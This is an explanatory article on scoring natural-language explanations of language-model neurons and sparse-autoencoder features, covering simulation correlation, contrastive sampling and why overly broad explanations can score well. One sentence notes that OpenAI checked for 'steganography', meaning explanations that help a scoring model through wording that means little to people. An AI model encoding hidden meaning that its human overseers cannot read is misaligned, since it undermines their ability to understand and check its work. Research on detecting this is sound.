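# Testing explanations of language-model features: simulation scores, contrastive controls and falsifiability

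## What is a feature explanation, and what is it supposed to predict?

A feature explanation is a short text, usually one sentence, that describes how one number inside a language model behaves, for instance that it rises on legal terms. A language model normally writes the explanation after reading passages in which the number was high. A language model, sometimes the same one, then reads only the explanation and tries to predict where else the number will be high. The explanation's score is the accuracy of those predictions. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts inside neural networks produce the networks' outputs. The method took its present form in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

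### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for every token, and the model ends with a probability for each possible next token. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces on a given token. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the passages on which its activation is highest and see what they have in common.

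The texts that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual hypothesis is that they result from superposition, in which a model represents more properties of text than it has neurons, so each property corresponds to a combination of neurons and each neuron belongs to many combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works only if each property is rare, because properties that often occurred together would interfere with one another.

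Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal state, a list of numbers x, as a sum with few terms:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the network learns in training, b is a constant, and each f is the activation of one feature on the current token. Training penalises the squared difference between the two sides and, in the original version, also the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops that second penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token. Either way, the sum can have far more possible terms than the model has neurons, as long as few are active at once. The full set of features in one SAE is called a dictionary.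 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

One of their features is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely is active on a mix of non-English languages. The feature is also much more specific than the neuron that fires on citations and Korean text. But the training objective contains only reconstruction and sparsity terms. Each feature comes out as a numbered column in a matrix, and a person or an automated method still has to work out what it represents.

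### The explainer and the scorer

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) use a typical method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens through a model in stretches of 256 and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, highlighted the active tokens and noted how strongly each was activated. The explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, read these passages and wrote an explanation. For one feature, the passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explanation described words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

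The scorer then receives the explanation and a different set of passages, only some of which activate the feature, and has to identify which ones do. The researchers compare its answers with the activations they recorded at the start.

An explanation depends on the corpus and on which passages the explainer is given. If a feature never fires in the corpus, the explainer has no passages to work from. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one dictionary of 131,000 never fired in their 10 million tokens. An explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a concise explanation that fits those but misses the weaker ones. Giving it an even spread from strong to weak sometimes leads to an explanation too broad to be informative.

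The scorer's task also varies. Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict an activation for every token, and they defined the simulation score as the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues report simulation scores of 0.55 for "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references", and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". Other researchers ask the scorer to judge, yes or no, whether the feature is active in a whole passage (detection) or on marked tokens within it (fuzzing).

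The method is still used, with more precautions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, each write one-sentence explanations and test the other's. The explainer and scorer receive passages from separate sets of articles. For each feature, the scorer receives up to 50 activating examples and 50 random inactive ones. A harder set contains inactive examples on which a similar feature fires.

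### Claims about inputs and claims about outputs

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, call a feature description "a hypothesis about its behavior". Testing the hypothesis requires turning an English sentence into definite predictions. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) do this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* by treating an explanation as a set of strings. For example, "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for an infinite set that includes "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002", and a tester approximates the set with a finite sample. The hypothesis is then that the activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no string outside it. The second condition is easy to neglect because the explainer usually works only from activating passages.

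Besides responding to inputs, an active feature changes the numbers in later layers and, through them, the probabilities of the next token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) therefore distinguishes two functions that an explanation might approximate. An input explanation approximates the function from text to activation, while an output explanation approximates the function from activation to the model's output, with the rest of the model's state held fixed.

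The text that activates a feature and the output it promotes can be closely related. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active on apostrophes, and when they removed it from the model's state, the prediction of "s" as the next token, as in "let's", weakened the most. The two can also differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes the concept of war in the output. A reader would not guess either from the other, and the feature makes sense only when they are combined, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

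For some features, the passages that activate them reveal almost nothing about what the feature does. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described one in a July 2024 blog post. From the activating passages, the explainer could identify only assorted function words and punctuation marks. The pattern became clear once it was given a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself". "This feature promotes gendered pronouns" is probably the right explanation, but to predict activations from it, a scorer must guess where the original model was about to produce a pronoun. That is much harder than spotting a word, so failing at it is only weak evidence that the explanation is false.

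Most pipelines nonetheless generate and test only input explanations. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* listed this as one of the method's limitations, with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might track the number of sentences, and the explanation would be the same. To tell which, researchers have to intervene by changing the feature's value while the model runs and observing the output.

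### Too broad and too narrow

Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", and nowhere else. This example from EleutherAI resembles a real neuron that Leo Gao found earlier, while working on the study by Bills and colleagues. That neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and Gao noticed that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

An explainer could describe this feature too broadly or too narrowly. "The word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers bus stops and full stops, while "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". To compare the effects of these mistakes, consider an invented test set of 1,000 passages. Twelve contain "don't stop", eight contain "won't stop", 80 contain "stop" in some other setting, and 900 do not contain the word. The feature is active in the 20 passages that contain "don't stop"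 or "won't stop".

An explanation predicts which passages activate a feature, and the feature's real activity is the truth against which those predictions are judged. A true positive (TP) is a passage that fits the explanation and activates the feature. A false positive (FP) fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature, while a false negative (FN) activates the feature but doesn't fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues call these Type I and Type II errors, respectively. A true negative (TN) neither fits the explanation nor activates the feature.

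| Measure | Formula | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | TP, FP, FN, TN | 20, 80, 0, 900 | 12, 0, 8, 980 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] / 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and an overly broad explanation sharply lowers it. Recall is the share of real activations that the explanation covers, and an overly narrow explanation lowers it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on activating and inactive passages.

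AUC, or AUROC, applies when the scorer gives a degree of confidence for each passage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the log odds of "Yes" over "No" as this confidence. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. If the scorer gives only a yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

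The explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would score 1 on every line. Of the two faulty explanations, the narrow one scores much higher on F1, but the broad one scores higher on balanced accuracy. The broad explanation's 80 false positives are four fifths of the passages it picks out, so its precision is low, but they are only 8% of the 980 inactive passages, so they barely reduce its balanced accuracy. The gap between the measures is wider for real features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating examples are less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature, so an explanation can pick out many times more inactive passages than active ones and still be correct on nearly all the inactive text.

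The choice of test passages matters for the same reason. Recall depends only on the activating passages, but precision also depends on how many passages about bus stops the tester includes. With none, the broad explanation would look perfect.

The original papers do not all apply these terms in the same direction. One can equally well treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, swaps false positives with false negatives and precision with recall. F1 stays the same, but balanced accuracy and AUC change. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as the detector when they describe its "specificity" (when the feature is on, the context is usually present) and "sensitivity" (when the context is present, the feature is usually on). With the explanation as predictor, specificity is recall and sensitivity is precision, and the 81% for the Arabic feature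 is a recall.

### A score in place of a reader

These measures are needed because language models have too many features for people to study by hand. For a single feature, a person could spend an afternoon reading a few hundred passages with "stop" in them and see the pattern. But GPT-2 already had 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI published an explanation for every one. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. At one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 130 years to go through them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, of which Gao and colleagues count 12 million as live. More recently, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*,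 released a set of dictionaries for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

Language models can write feature explanations cheaply. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. For one comparison in the same project, the models explained 350 features and the human annotator explained 35.

Researchers therefore use the score to make decisions that a human reader would otherwise make. Paulo and colleagues use it to filter out bad explanations, and they propose using it to train better explainers and to detect when a whole dictionary is of poor quality. If the explanation "the word 'stop'" gets a high score, it passes the filter, and an explainer trained on the score learns to write more explanations like it.

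## How does simulation turn an explanation into a score?

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023. It tests an explanation by using it to predict the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Later researchers applied simulation to sparse autoencoder features and changed the prompts, the passages and sometimes the type of correlation.

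### From an explanation to predicted activations

The neurons in the 2023 study belong to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator, the study's term for the scorer.

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and kept the passages on which each neuron was most active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the sample had 50,000 texts and that the top 20 were used for the explanation, while *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports five excerpts of 64 tokens each. Both could be right if the five excerpts came from the top 20 texts. The explainer received these passages as a list with one token per line and, according to EleutherAI, the activation after each token. The activations were rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10 so that very different neurons looked alike to GPT-4.

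The scorer, GPT-4, gets a fresh prompt containing the explanation, a few worked examples from other neurons, and a new passage without the neuron's real activations. The prompt lists the whole passage with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, which is faster than sending a separate prompt for every token and asking for a number. As GPT-4 processes the prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next token at every position, so it doesn't need to generate any text. At each "unknown", the researchers read off the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the weighted average. If GPT-4 gives 0 a probability of 0.7, 5 a probability of 0.2 and 10 a probability of 0.1, the predicted activation is 0 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.

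The predictions are on a scale from 0 to 10, but one neuron's activations may peak at 3 and another's at 40. Calibration converts the predictions to the neuron's own units by fitting a straight line, α × prediction + β. This matters when the predicted values replace the real ones inside GPT-2, but it doesn't change the correlation between predicted and real activations as long as α is positive.

### The correlation

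The score is Pearson's correlation coefficient. With a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the formula is:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Each sum runs over all tokens in all test passages together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

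Calibration does not change the score when it replaces every prediction p with αp + β, where α is positive. The average prediction becomes αp̄ + β, so β cancels in every difference p − p̄, and each difference is multiplied by α. The numerator is therefore multiplied by α, and so is the denominator, which contains the square root of α², so the ratio stays the same. If α is negative, the score changes sign. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proves that OpenAI's calibration step leaves the score unchanged, and adds that this does not hold in general for curved transformations, such as squaring every prediction.

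Suppose a feature's activation is 8 on the third of eight tokens and 0 on the others. The scorer predicts 8 on the third and sixth tokens and 0 on the others. The real activations average 1 and the predictions average 2. In the numerator, the third token contributes (8 − 1)(8 − 2) = 42, the sixth contributes (0 − 1)(8 − 2) = −6, and the other six contribute 2 each, for a total of 48. The two sums in the denominator are 56 and 96, and the square root of their product is about 73.3. The score is 48 / 73.3, or about 0.65.

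| Predictions for the eight tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 0 8 0 0 8 0 0 | 0.65 |
| 0 0 4 0 0 4 0 0 | 0.65 |
| 0 0 8 0 0 4 0 0 | 0.88 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 8 0 0 | −0.14 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | undefined |

The score measures the pattern of the activations, not their size, so a scorer that always predicts a quarter of the true value gets a perfect score. The score also rises when the scorer is less sure of a wrong prediction. Halving the prediction on the wrong token raises the score from 0.65 to 0.88, and a weighted average over the numbers 0 to 10 has the advantage that it can reflect this uncertainty. If every prediction is the same, the score is undefined because its denominator is zero.

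Because the sums pool all the passages, a scorer can also raise its score by predicting which passages are active, even if it picks the wrong tokens within them. Chen gives a formula that separates the two contributions.

### Which passages to test on

Many neurons, and nearly all SAE features, are inactive on most random text, which makes their explanations hard to score on it, even though it is what the model normally processes. Take a feature that fires on one token in 10,000. Ten random passages of 64 tokens contain 640 tokens, so the feature has about a 6% chance of firing at all. In the other 94% of samples, the real activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Even when the feature does fire, the score depends on one or two tokens and would vary widely between samples.

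A much larger sample would solve this, but the scorer has to process every token. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 features on a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. That is 12 to 25 cents per feature, and a feature this rare would most likely not fire anywhere in that context.

OpenAI's solution was top-and-random sampling, which gives the scorer five passages from among those that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The top passages guarantee some strong activations, while the random ones lower the score of an explanation that fits almost any text. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all its activity. OpenAI's researchers still wanted to know whether their method would work if someone solved that problem, so they included the strongest activations, where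 a simple explanation is most likely to hold.

The drawback is that the score describes an artificial mixture of passages. Half come from the extreme top of the neuron's activation range, which random text almost never reaches, and few come from the middle. OpenAI therefore claims only that an explanation scoring at least 0.8 accounts, according to GPT-4, for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Scores on random passages alone were lower.

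### What the 2023 study found

Most of the explanations for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. Chen calculates an average score of 0.160 from GPT-4's stored predictions for a sample of 400 neurons, and Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, so a score of 0.15 means the fit accounts for about 2% of the variation.

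A score of 0.8 corresponds to explaining 64% of the variance in a neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. It said that most of these neurons were "not very interesting" and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones. Huang and colleagues later audited the explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

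A score can be low because the explainer missed the pattern, because the scorer misapplied a good explanation, or because the neuron has no short description. The study has some evidence on each. Explanations by human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's, so the low scores were partly due to the explainer, but the human explanations scored low too. Larger scorers predicted better, though even GPT-4 did not simulate as well as people did. Scores were also lower for neurons in later layers, which OpenAI suggested may be harder to explain, and fell steeply as the explained model grew. Training models with a different activation function (the formula that sets a neuron's output) raised the scores, and so did searching for combinations of neurons that the scorer could predict better.

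The researchers also tried revising the explanations. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran these through GPT-2 to get the real activations, and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation using the results. For the "don't stop" neuron, GPT-4 might propose "the bus stop". If the neuron did not activate, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would be too broad. Revision raised the scores, though OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the gain. The counterexamples provide evidence of what does not activate the neuron, which the top passages mostly lack.

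All these results depend on correlation being a sensible measure, and the study checked it in two ways. The more demanding check, ablation scoring, puts the simulated activations back into GPT-2:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the distance between GPT-2's normal next-token probabilities and those it computes when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(average) is the same distance when the neuron is held at its average activation. Both distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero for identical distributions, averaged over tokens and texts. If D(simulated) is 0.002 and D(average) is 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the replacement does not affect the output, and 0 means that the simulation is no better than the constant average. For this score, the simulated activations must be calibrated to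 the neuron's real range, because a predicted 10 in a neuron that never exceeds 3 would distort the output.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht report that the researchers mostly used correlation instead, having found it a reasonable proxy. This agreement supports using correlation, since the predictions could have been wrong on the tokens that matter most to the output. But it does not test any claim about what the neuron does, because the explanation supplies only the predicted activations, and GPT-2's own weights determine their effect.

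The second check was for explanations that help GPT-4 predict activations through wording that means little to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this "steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary text. The researchers asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

### Adapting simulation to sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues adopted the method for SAE features five months later, with Anthropic's Claude 2 as explainer and scorer. They objected to top-and-random sampling because an SAE feature does not activate on most random passages, so the test mainly measures whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. They had also found that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their top passages.

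They therefore divided each feature's range of activations into equal intervals and sampled from every interval. Claude wrote each explanation from 49 examples: ten from the top interval, 24 from the lower ones, five from random text, and ten in which the feature's top tokens appeared in other contexts. Claude also received lists of the tokens that the feature makes more and less likely to come next. For the test, Claude predicted activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each, or 540 tokens in all. Six examples were from the top interval, 24 from the lower ones and ten from random text. The other 20 had the feature's top tokens in other contexts, where an explanation that only names the tokens is likely to fail.

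Bricken and colleagues also replaced Pearson's correlation with Spearman's, which applies the same formula to the ranks of the values. Spearman's correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the values, including nonlinear ones that change Pearson's. But the two measures gave almost identical distributions of scores. A feature scored zero when Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0. Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

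The sample still contained far more activations than ordinary text does, so the researchers tried weighting each example by how common its kind is in the corpus. Tokens from random examples had a weight of 1, and tokens from an interval were weighted by the feature's overall firing rate times the share of its activations that fall in that interval. Most of their features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. For a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, all the specially selected examples together weigh less than a single random token. A scorer could then do well by almost always predicting zero, while a few false positives were enough to ruin the score of an otherwise good explanation. Many features' scores dropped close to zero. The weighting is correct in principle, but it brings back the problem that led OpenAI to add top passages.

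Templeton and colleagues used the same procedure in 2024 on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus writing the explanations and predicting held-out activations. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features again scored significantly higher on average. They also tried a different test, in which Claude 3 Opus read text that activated a feature and rated how well the text matched the explanation. Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward explanations, and the strongest activations all matched closely. This test takes less compute than predicting every token, but it doesn't penalize overly broad explanations because it includes no text where the feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its explanation.

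### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

Simulation is now one test among several. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses it as one of four metrics for SAE features, with Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer. Gemini Flash writes a list of numbers between 0 and 10, decimals allowed, so the researchers do not need access to its token probabilities. Chen's scorer, a commercial model called Jev, is closer to the 2023 design because it returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. Scores from these two set-ups are hard to compare, even when both are Pearson correlations.

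Simulation is particularly useful when there is no reference explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests models trained to describe internal states, including 1,550 SAE features held out from training. Those features already have descriptions, so a judge model can compare the new descriptions with the existing ones. The study also tests explanations of a model's full internal state at a token, and of the difference between two such states. These have no existing descriptions, so the explanations are scored by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

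*NeuronScope* (2026) uses activations to improve explanations, much as OpenAI did with counterexamples. It splits a neuron's activity into groups with different meanings and repeatedly revises the explanation in response to the neuron's activations. The resulting explanations have significantly higher correlations than those written in a single pass. This method suits polysemantic neurons, for which one sentence about the top passages is unlikely to be enough.

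The method has also been applied beyond text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) computes the correlation only over image tokens for neurons that respond to images, and only over text tokens for those that respond to text. For neurons that respond to both, it averages the two correlations. *DUNE* (2026) uses an image model as the scorer instead of a language model. A smaller image model first helps choose a single concept for each unit. The scorer then estimates how strongly that concept is present in held-out images, and a fitted weight turns the estimate into a predicted activation. The correlation covers all the held-out images, so it includes the weak and moderate activations that top-and-random sampling mostly leaves out.

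## How can a wrong explanation get a high correlation?

With top-and-random sampling, a simulation score depends on only ten passages. An explanation can be wrong about much other text and still score well if the mistake doesn't show up in those ten passages. To measure how serious this problem is, Huang and colleagues tested some of the highest-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons on sentences chosen to reveal errors.

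### High scores and low precision

The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To check whether a neuron activates on everything its explanation covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. More than 95% of these sentences were valid when checked by hand, and the researchers removed the rest. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation, to see whether the neuron activates on anything else.

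On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. When the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the explanations contain information about their neurons.

Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores were no better as measured by F1 (the correlation was −0.1). One reason may be that all 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, since correlations tend to be weaker when one variable covers a narrow range. The result therefore doesn't show whether explanations that score 0.8 are better than those that score 0.1. But it suggests that raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 would not remove the inaccurate explanations.

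Some of the errors show what the explainer missed. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and does not activate on days of the week that do not follow "on", so the preposition is apparently part of the pattern. Another explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that "a negligible impact" became "a drastic impact", the neuron activated about as strongly. They inspected 100 explanations that had false negatives, and at least six involved antonyms like these. In most cases, the strings that the explanation did not cover formed a coherent but unrelated concept, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

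This test is stricter than OpenAI's claim about its explanations, which covered only a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, so if a neuron responds strongly to weekdays and weakly to websites, the websites count as false negatives. That may explain part of the low recall. It can't explain the low precision, because even a very weak activation would have counted as a success. The precision figure is limited in another way, because it counts each of the 20 listed strings equally, however rare it is in real text. A neuron for color words that responds to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta" loses as much precision as it would for missing a common color.

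### The "2000 and 2001" example

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two measures with an invented neuron that activates only on "2000". The explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what it covers is wrong. Let p be the share of texts in the corpus that contain "2001". A random text lacks "2001" with probability 1 − p, and five random texts all lack it with probability (1 − p)⁵. The probability that at least one of the five contains it is therefore:

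1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 5p − 10p² + … ≈ 5p

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", this probability is 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, no random text contains "2001", so the scorer can't make the mistake and the explanation can get a perfect score. A tester would need 693 random texts for an even chance of including "2001", and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

The real probability is probably somewhat higher than 5p, because the five top passages may also contain "2001". Texts that mention one year often mention the next. But a single false positive lowers the correlation only a little. Suppose the ten passages have 640 tokens in total, the neuron activates equally strongly on one "2000" in each top passage, and one random passage contains "2001". The scorer predicts six equal activations, and five are right. The correlation is 0.91, still well above the cutoff of 0.8.

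### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues examined which metrics can detect an explanation that is too broad or too narrow. Their first example uses six test images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on pets.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

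IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For a neuron that activates on pets, recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" the same score as "pet". Of the three metrics, only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than both alternatives.

Two general tests follow from this example. Let a be the neuron's activations on n inputs, and let c be the labels for the correct concept, with a 1 where the concept is present and a 0 elsewhere. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability ½, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test changes each 0 to a 1 with probability m / (n − m), where m is the number of 1s in c. Since there are n − m zeros, this adds m labels on average and doubles the size of the concept. If c* is the altered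 set of labels, the change in a metric s is:

Δs = average of s(a, c*) − s(a, c)

The researchers rescaled every metric to a 0 to 1 range and measured the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric needed a share above 90% in both tests, on real neurons from eight image and text settings and also on simulated "ideal" neurons whose activations match a concept perfectly.

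| Metric | Missing labels: real, ideal | Extra labels: real, ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 99.4%, 100% | 99.9%, 100% |
| Pearson's, top-and-random | 87.8%, 100% | 60.3%, 43.6% |
| Spearman's correlation | 64.1%, 67.2% | 49.2%, 44.1% |
| Spearman's, top-and-random | 80.0%, 100% | 59.8%, 19.7% |
| F1 | 93.7%, 100% | 99.8%, 100% |
| Recall | 98.7%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Precision | 45.7%, 0% | 99.8%, 100% |
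| Balanced accuracy | 98.7%, 100% | 53.7%, 60.0% |
| AUC | 95.0%, 100% | 59.2%, 60.0% |

Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson's correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity, and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall). Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC failed the extra-labels test, so they are too lenient with broad explanations. Precision failed the missing-labels test, as did the difference in mean activation between inputs with and without the concept, and versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that treat the neuron as the predictor. Plain accuracy and Spearman's correlation failed both tests. Two other metrics gave mixed results. With top-and-random sampling, neither Pearson's nor Spearman's correlation passed.

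The researchers got almost the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which may resemble real mistakes more closely. For example, replacing "pet" with "animal" adds bears and monkeys, not random images. The researchers regard passing the test as a minimum requirement for a metric, not as proof that it is good.

Their second comparison uses neurons whose function is already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Each metric scores every combination of neuron and explanation, and a good metric ranks the correct combinations above the incorrect ones. The ranking's AUPRC is 1 if it is perfect and near 0 if it is random. On all inputs, Pearson's correlation had the highest average AUPRC, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, while Spearman's correlation scored only 0.085. With top-and-random sampling, Pearson's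 correlation fell to 0.661, slightly below recall, and Spearman's correlation scored 0.342. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that last-layer neurons may differ from those deeper inside a network.

Oikarinen and colleagues classify the method that Bricken and colleagues used for SAE features as Spearman's correlation with top-and-random sampling. This is a little harsh, because they simulated a sample of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, without the examples that Bricken and colleagues added to catch overly broad explanations.

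### Why rare activation matters

Most metrics that fail do so because the concept is rare. Suppose an explanation fits every input that activates a feature and just as many that do not. The table gives the explanation's score on a large random sample for features of different rarity. The last row gives the probability that 25 random inputs include at least one false positive.

| Share of inputs that activate the feature | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
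|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.944 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.99995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chance of a false positive in 25 random inputs | 93% | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

As in the "stop" example, balanced accuracy hardly registers the false positives. F1 ignores the true negatives altogether, so it stays the same. Pearson's correlation does include them, but their influence disappears when activations are rare. If activations and predictions are both yes-or-no values, the correlation is then approximately:

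r ≈ TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)] = √(precision × recall)

An explanation with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 has a correlation of about 0.71, however rare the feature is. Pearson's correlation therefore penalizes a broad explanation heavily on a large random sample.

Top-and-random sampling removes the penalty because the false positives are usually missing from the sample. The last row of the table uses the formula from the "2001" example with 25 random inputs instead of five. The ideal neurons of Oikarinen and colleagues activated on 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of inputs. The probability that the sample contains a false positive, averaged across those five rates, is 43.6%, which is also how often Pearson's correlation detected the extra labels.

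The problem is therefore caused more by the sampling than by the correlation. It matters most for SAE features, which activate so rarely that they belong at the right-hand end of the table.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that a tester can still oversample the top inputs if the calculation corrects for it, as Bricken and colleagues tried to do with their weights. This removes the bias on average, but with five random texts, 99.5% of tests would still lack "2001". In the other 0.5%, the text with "2001" would get such a large weight that it would ruin the score. A reliable correction needs many more random texts, or passages picked because they fit the explanation, as in the test by Huang and colleagues.

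### Choosing explanations by their scores

The flaw does more harm when researchers use the score to choose between explanations. Suppose a feature activates in one text in 1,000. A narrow explanation covers 80% of the feature's activations and has no false positives. A broad explanation covers all of them but fits ten times as many texts as the feature activates in. On a large random sample, the narrow explanation has a correlation of about √0.8 = 0.89, and the broad one about √0.1 = 0.32.

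With top-and-random sampling, the order reverses. If the narrow explanation misses one of the five top passages, it scores 0.89. The broad explanation covers all five and has a 96% chance of producing no false positives in the random passages, in which case it scores 1. Even with one false positive, it would score 0.91. Training an explainer on this score would therefore penalize it for missing a top passage but barely discourage excessive breadth.

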